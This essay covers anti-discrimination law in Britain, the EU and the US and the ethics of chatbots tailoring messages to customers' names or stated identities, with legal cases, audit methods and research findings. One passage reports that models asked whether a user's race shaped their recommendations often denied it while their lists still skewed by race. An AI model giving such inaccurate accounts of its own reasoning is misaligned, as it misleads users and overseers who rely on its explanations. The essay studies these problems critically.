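Direct discrimination, Britain's version of disparate treatment, does not require intent to discriminate. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr. James, who was 61, had to pay 75 pence while his wife got in free. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that this was sex discrimination, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners. In Nagarajan v London Regional Transport (1999), the Lords added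 that a person can discriminate without being aware of it.

Names raise the same difficulty about proxies as in the United States, because a name only suggests a race, whereas pension age matched sex exactly. In Lee v Ashers Baking Company (2018), the Supreme Court treated the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only if the proxy was inseparable from the protected characteristic. A lender could argue that a name is not inseparable from race. The borrower would answer that the chatbot reacted to the race her name suggests, so race itself was the reason. Once she proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none. A well-designed matched-pair audit would probably shift the burden of proof to the lender.

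A provider can't justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age. It can justify indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, by showing that its practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In Essop v Home Office (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants don't have to explain why a practice puts their group at a disadvantage. This helps customers who can show that a chatbot handles their dialect badly but can't inspect the model to find out why.

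Even slight harm can be enough for a claim. In Gill v El Vino (1982), the Court of Appeal found that a London wine bar had treated women less favorably than men by serving them only at tables and not at the bar. Courts can also compensate customers for injured feelings when they have lost no money. A customer still has to show that her treatment was worse, not just different, so a plainer message wouldn't be enough if it was just as useful and polite.

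Britain has no general law on AI, but two sets of rules affect chatbots that make decisions. Since February 2026, revised data protection rules have given people the right to contest significant decisions that companies make without meaningful human involvement. A $30 waiver may be too small to count as significant, but a refusal to offer a payment plan might qualify. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, has required them since 2023 to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. British lenders therefore have to look for the kind of gap that the CFPB no longer treats as a violation.

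### The European Union

EU law has similar definitions but covers fewer groups in consumer services. A 2000 directive bans direct and indirect discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in goods and services. A 2004 directive does the same for sex but exempts the content of advertising. No general EU directive bans discrimination based on age or religion in services, but many member states have their own laws against it.

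The EU's highest court set a low threshold of harm in CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (2015). An electricity company had mounted its meters less than two meters above the ground elsewhere, but at least six meters up in a mostly Roma district, where residents could hardly read them. The court ruled that less favorable treatment doesn't have to violate some other right, and that indirect discrimination doesn't require a serious or obvious disadvantage. It also took into account that the practice was offensive and stigmatizing, which could help a customer who complains about a condescending message.

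The court has been more cautious about proxies. In Jyske Finans (2017), a Danish lender asked a customer for extra proof of identity because his driving license showed that he was born in Bosnia. The court found no ethnic discrimination, since a country of birth doesn't by itself establish ethnic origin. A lender whose chatbot asks people with foreign-sounding names for more documents would probably rely on this case. A customer could reply that a name often suggests ethnicity more directly than a birthplace does.

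The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even where there is no discrimination. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a chatbot that frightens indebted customers into payments they can't afford, but not to an ordinary sales pitch. Since August 2026 companies also have to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, though the EU has moved to postpone these duties. They usually wouldn't apply to a chatbot that only handles late fees.

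### A cooler tone, a missing plan and a smaller waiver

Suppose a lender's chatbot treats a customer named Walsh better than one named Washington, and a sound audit has traced the difference to the race that each name suggests. The table gives a rough assessment of Washington's chances of winning a legal claim over each type of difference on its own.

| Difference | ECOA | Section 1981 | Britain and the EU |
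|---|---|---|---|
| Washington gets a cooler tone | Weak | Very weak | Possible |
| Only Walsh hears about a hardship plan | Strong | Uncertain | Strong |
| Washington gets $15 off and Walsh $30 | Strong | Strong on harm, weak on intent | Strong |

**The cooler tone.** ECOA covers "all dealings", so it covers the message, but federal courts require a concrete injury, and a missing greeting may not count as one if Washington got the same help and the same money. Her case would be stronger if the tone had made her give up on a request. Under Section 1981, a cool message falls far short of "markedly hostile". In Britain, where the manner of service counts, she could win by showing that a reasonable customer would consider the message worse, but the compensation would probably be small.

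**The missing hardship plan** closely matches the commentary's example of a creditor that gives men more comprehensive information than women. Washington would have to show that she was in a similar position to Walsh, and her loss would be clearer if she qualified for the plan and paid more without it. She may never find out that the plan exists, so an audit or a regulator is more likely to uncover the violation than a complaint from her. A Section 1981 claim is less promising because it requires intent, and the lender could argue that it would have given her the plan if she had asked. In Britain, a service that includes less help counts as lower quality.

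Washington's smaller waiver left her $15 worse off, which is enough of a loss under ECOA, British law and EU law. The lender's best defense would be a legitimate reason for the difference, such as her payment record, but the audit has already ruled that out. The lender could also argue that nobody intended the result. That defense would fail in Britain and should fail under ECOA, but it could well succeed under Section 1981.

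The answers change if dialect caused the difference and the chatbot treats everyone who writes in AAVE alike. Washington would then need a disparate-impact claim, which the CFPB no longer recognizes under ECOA and which Section 1981 has never allowed. She could still bring one under the Fair Housing Act if the loan were a mortgage, or under some states' laws. British and EU law would require the lender to justify the practice, and it would be hard to name a legitimate aim for giving smaller waivers to people who write in a dialect.

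## When tailoring a message to identity is wrong

A US phone company that wrote more curtly to Black customers than to white ones would probably break no federal law, but many people would say it had wronged its Black customers. A hotel's chatbot, by contrast, wrongs nobody when it gives a different list of restaurants to a guest who asks for halal food. An ethical account of tailoring must explain why these cases differ.

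### The case for tailoring

Customers differ in what they know and how they like to be addressed. A first-time borrower may need a plain explanation of how late fees build up, which someone who works at a bank wouldn't need. Matching a customer's register can also be courteous. Three formal paragraphs may seem cold to someone who wrote "hey, quick question". Eloundou and colleagues note that expected benefit can justify even tailoring by demographic group. If a certain kind of reply suits most people in a group, sending it to that group may please more customers than sending everyone the same text.

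Sending everyone the same text can also be a problem, because the standard reply may suit some groups better than others. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models about 120,000 requests to recommend universities or neighborhoods. Some requests gave no hint of the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or a racially associated interest or organization, and some stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Revealing their race changed the lists for other users but made little difference for white users. The researchers conclude that the default already suits white users and that everyone else has to disclose more to get the same service. But they measured how well a list suited a user by the share of people of the user's own race in each place, and a Black student who mainly wants a good engineering program may be happy with the default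 list.

Sometimes identical treatment is simply a mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models treat groups differently when they should. One question describes a store that bans head coverings and asks which one it could refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap and not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religion. In half of the questions the difference between groups matters, and in the other half it doesn't. The study used two scores:

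- Difference awareness = A ÷ (A + B + C)
- Contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + D + E)

On questions where the difference between groups matters, A, B and C count how often the model picks the right group, picks the wrong group, and treats the groups alike. D and E count how often it picks one group or the other when it should have treated them alike. For example, a model that picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the difference matters, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 questions where it doesn't, scores 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6 on difference awareness and 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75 on contextual awareness.

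GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B had nearly perfect scores on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of these measures. Instructing models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. With that instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. A bank that tells its chatbot to treat all customers identically could therefore stop it from telling a 67-year-old about an account for people over 65.

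Wang and colleagues ran their tests in late 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and argue that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Having the models decide whether a group difference was relevant before answering produced the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. That score alone doesn't show whether a model now draws distinctions too often. The questions also involve value judgments, such as whether to make an effort to recruit more Black college teachers, and reasonable people may disagree with the official answers.

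### The case against guessing

The guest who asked for halal food said what she wanted. A name is much weaker evidence of what a customer wants. Tailoring a message to a name means guessing the customer's group and then guessing what this member of the group prefers.

Suppose a customer's name makes it 80% likely that she belongs to a group in which 60% of people prefer a short explanation, compared with 50% of everyone else. The chance that she prefers a short one is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%, so a short explanation will be the wrong choice 42% of the time and a long one 58% of the time. If both mistakes are equally bad, the company should tailor the message and send the short one. But a customer who gets too much detail can skim it, while one who gets too little may not know what is missing. If an unwanted short explanation is more than about 1.4 times (58 ÷ 42) as bad as an unwanted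 long one, the company should send the long one or ask her which she prefers.

The mistakes also fall repeatedly on the same people. If a model leaves out details a customer wants because of her name, it may do so in every message, and if her bank, airline and phone company all use that model, each may make the same wrong assumption about her. She also didn't ask any of them to consider her group. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 19% of job applicants had altered their names because of concerns about discrimination.

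Current models may not be adapting usefully to groups. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, the way a prompt signaled race affected the answers more than which race it signaled. This result gives little support to the idea that models can tailor their answers to each group's needs. Race was irrelevant to the right answers in that study, though, so models might adapt better where it is relevant.

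### Four accounts of what makes a difference wrong

Philosophers disagree about why discrimination is wrong, and their accounts give different answers about everyday messages. Consider four cases:

- **Simpler explanation:** A lender's chatbot explains late fees to Lakisha Washington in plainer words than it uses for Emily Walsh, but leaves nothing out.
- **Restaurant:** A guest named Nguyen asks a hotel's chatbot where to have dinner, and it suggests a Vietnamese restaurant because of her surname.
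- **Warmer reply:** A bank's chatbot answers questions about an investment account more warmly when the customer is a woman, but doesn't mention the annual fee.
- **Sales push:** A phone company's chatbot recommends an extended warranty once to younger customers, and three times, with a deadline, to customers over 65.

| Case | Worse outcomes | Stereotyping | Demeaning treatment | Interference with choice |
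|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler explanation | Not wrong if it's equally useful | Wrong | Probably wrong | Slightly wrong |
| Restaurant | Hardly wrong | Wrong | Unclear | Wrong |
| Warmer reply | Wrong | Wrong | Probably wrong | Wrong |
| Sales push | Wrong if they buy something they don't need | Wrong if it assumes they are gullible | Probably wrong | Wrong |

If discrimination is wrong because it leads to worse outcomes, an auditor can look for it by counting dollars, options and errors. But discrimination can seem wrong even when it does no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. She soon finds a better-paid job and never learns why he fired her. One reply is that she was still harmed in one respect, since she lost that job. Another is that a general rule against discrimination prevents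 harm overall, even if breaking it is sometimes harmless. The second reply suits a company that sends millions of messages, because it can't check each one for harm but can adopt a rule against guessing preferences from names.

On the stereotyping account, the guess itself can wrong the customer. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, defines stereotyping as judging a person by real or apparent group membership, and argues that it can wrong someone even when the generalization is true. Ms. Nguyen might love Vietnamese food and still resent the assumption that she does. But Beeghly also shows that stereotyping isn't always wrong. A lost child who looks for someone in a store uniform judges a stranger by group membership without wronging anyone.

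Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, uses "stereotype" only for false or misleading generalizations that people hold onto despite the evidence, but he adds that valid generalizations can also be misused. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States, but a teacher shouldn't treat a Latino student as a likely dropout. She might, however, watch more closely for signs of trouble and step in earlier. Similarly, a lender that finds its older customers often miss online notices could also send them paper copies, but it shouldn't assume that an older customer can't understand the full terms.

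Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues that drawing a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans them by treating them as having lower moral worth. In her view, only someone with power over the victim can do this, and a lender has power over a borrower. What an act expresses depends on history and social context, not on anyone's intentions, so her account is easy to apply to a chatbot without deciding whether a model has attitudes. Simplifying an explanation because a name sounds Black is worse than simplifying it because a name is short, since racists have long portrayed Black people as unintelligent. The restaurant suggestion is harder to judge because it may imply that Ms. Nguyen is foreign without implying that she is inferior.

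Critics of accounts like Hellman's doubt that social meaning matters by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tourist who uses a slur without knowing what it means. If the slur does no harm and the tourist is not to blame for the ignorance, it is unclear what makes using it wrong. Private chats add another problem, because Washington never sees Walsh's reply and so can't tell that hers is simpler. Hellman could answer that the practice as a whole is demeaning, even if only an audit would reveal it.

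Moreau argues in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* that discrimination can also interfere with people's freedom to make choices without other people's assumptions about them getting in the way. She discusses a Colorado baker who refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple. Another bakery gave them a cake for free, but this didn't undo the wrong, because the refusal had already made their sexuality an issue in planning their wedding. Moreau applies the idea to small choices as well as large ones, so it could cover the dinner recommendation to Ms. Nguyen, who wanted to know where to eat and now has to think about what the hotel assumes about her.

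Sangiovanni (2024), in *Discrimination Pluralism and Social Subordination*, denies that this kind of freedom provides a separate objection to discrimination. One reason for doubt is that a single odd suggestion hardly burdens anyone's choices, and a trait becomes a constant burden only when many people treat it as a disadvantage. The account is also harder to apply to differences that customers never notice. A woman who isn't told about the annual fee because of an assumption about women has less information for her decision, but she isn't thinking about her sex when she makes it.

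Other philosophers think discrimination is wrong because the discriminator is disrespectful. This account is hard to apply to a chatbot but can apply to a company. Moreau has argued that someone who unjustifiably disadvantages a group without meaning to may be negligent, because they have failed to give its members' interests equal weight. A bank that never checks whether its chatbot tells women about fees could be negligent in this way.

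Under all four accounts in the table, the missing fee is objectionable, and so is the sales push in most circumstances. The accounts differ on the simpler explanation and the restaurant, where the customer may lose nothing. In *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025), Beeghly accepts that several wrongs tend to occur together and that none is present in every case. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, objects that this leaves people with no way to settle a dispute about a particular case. This is a serious problem for a company, because its staff need to know what to tell the chatbot.

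### Stated and inferred preferences

A company can avoid much of this dispute by asking customers what they want. If Washington writes "please keep it simple", giving her a simpler explanation respects her choice and requires no guess about her group. But her request covers only the wording. She hasn't agreed to hear about fewer options, just as an older customer who asks for help choosing a phone hasn't agreed to a more aggressive sales pitch.

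Stating an identity is different from stating a preference:

| What the customer provides | A reasonable response | What the chatbot shouldn't assume |
|---|---|---|
| "Please keep it short" | A short answer with a link to the full terms | That she wants fewer options |
| "I'm 70. Do you have any discounts?" | Every discount she qualifies for, including those based on age | That she needs simpler language |
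| "I'm Vietnamese. Where should I eat?" | A varied list, or a question about what she likes | That she wants Vietnamese food |
| The surname Nguyen | The correct spelling of her name | Her background or tastes |

In the models that Kantharuban and colleagues tested, stating a race had the largest effect on recommendations, but mentioning an interest or organization associated with a race also consistently shifted the lists toward places with more people of that race. Dialect had a small effect that was only occasionally significant. Some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to the interest itself, since someone who volunteers in Black neighborhoods might want to live in one regardless of her race.

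Even when users stated their race, the tailoring was often crude. Only 7.8% of the Black residents of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago lived in the neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users in those cities. The models also worded their recommendations differently when requests differed only in dialect, emphasizing part-time work more to Black users and lenient admissions more to Hispanic users.

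The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The answers were often misleading. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered no to Black users, the neighborhoods it had recommended were 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when the request contained no hint of race. When it answered yes, the average was 36.5%. The pattern varied in strength. For GPT-4o mini's university recommendations to Black users, the figure was 11.18% when the model answered no, almost identical to the 11.17% when the request contained no hint of race.

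These models are all old now, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's explanation of why it wrote something. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that users should know when a system has inferred their identity and be able to control how it uses that information. A company could do this in its software, for example by showing "Short replies: on, because you asked for them in March" next to a button that turns the setting off.

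### Small differences across millions of messages

A gap that no customer would notice can still affect many people. Eloundou and colleagues warn that subtle biases could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if no single user detects them. On one version of the worse-outcomes account, the harm of discrimination builds up from many acts that each make a disadvantaged group slightly worse off.

A company's choice of a model and a system prompt affects every message it sends, so changing that one choice can make a large difference. The usual objection, that one act contributes too little for stopping it to make a difference, applies better to the households that Arneson (2006) discusses in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, whose choices of where to live reflect a mild racial preference. Together these choices may cause great harm, although each may be morally permissible.

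Suppose a lender's chatbot talks to two million Black borrowers a year and is 1 percentage point less likely to mention a payment plan to them than to other borrowers. That gap keeps 20,000 of them from hearing about the plan each year. If 5% of those 20,000 would have enrolled and saved $100 each, the group loses $100,000.

Some would reply that trivial gaps aren't injustices, however many messages they affect. If two million people each get an explanation that is half a school grade plainer, it's hard to find anyone with a serious complaint. With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, so treating every significant gap as discrimination could lead companies to remove useful adaptations and make people take serious cases less seriously.

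This reply is convincing for small differences in style that everyone in a group shares. It is much less convincing for payment plans, where a small average gap means that 1 in 100 borrowers loses the chance to hear about the plan while most lose nothing. A difference in style could also matter if it reinforced a stereotype across many companies, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine the real-world effects of the differences they measured.

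### Choosing a threshold in advance

Alexander and colleagues also asked people which of two biased AI decisions more urgently needed a review. People tended to pick decisions that were relevant to many people, that had high stakes, or in which all the simulated members of a group had chosen the same thing. The size of the gap mattered less. Choosing what to investigate isn't the same as judging what is unjust, but the results suggest that a single cutoff for every kind of difference would poorly fit people's concerns.

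A lender could instead set a separate threshold for each kind of difference before it collects any data. These values are only examples:

| Difference between groups | Largest acceptable gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fee waivers | 1 percentage point | Each lost waiver costs a borrower $30 |
| Mentions of a payment plan | 1 percentage point | Borrowers who don't hear about the plan can't ask for it |
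| Reading level, with the same facts | 1 school grade | Few customers would notice a smaller difference |
| Insults, threats and false claims | None | One message can do serious harm, so staff should review each case |

The people who set these thresholds shouldn't know which group the data will favor. They could ask whether they would accept the same gap if it hurt white borrowers instead of Black ones. They should also consult customers from the groups most likely to lose, who may care about a difference that staff consider trivial. The lender should record the thresholds, the reasons for them and any kinds of tailoring it considers justified, such as telling older customers about age-based discounts.

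Strict thresholds require large samples. Showing that a gap is smaller than one point takes about nine times as many replies as showing that it is smaller than three, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. A lender that can't afford a large enough sample should report that its audit was inconclusive and keep the original threshold.

A threshold should excuse only unintended gaps. If a lender told its chatbot to refuse one extra waiver in every 200 requests from Black borrowers, the gap would be within the one-point limit, but the lender would still be wronging them.
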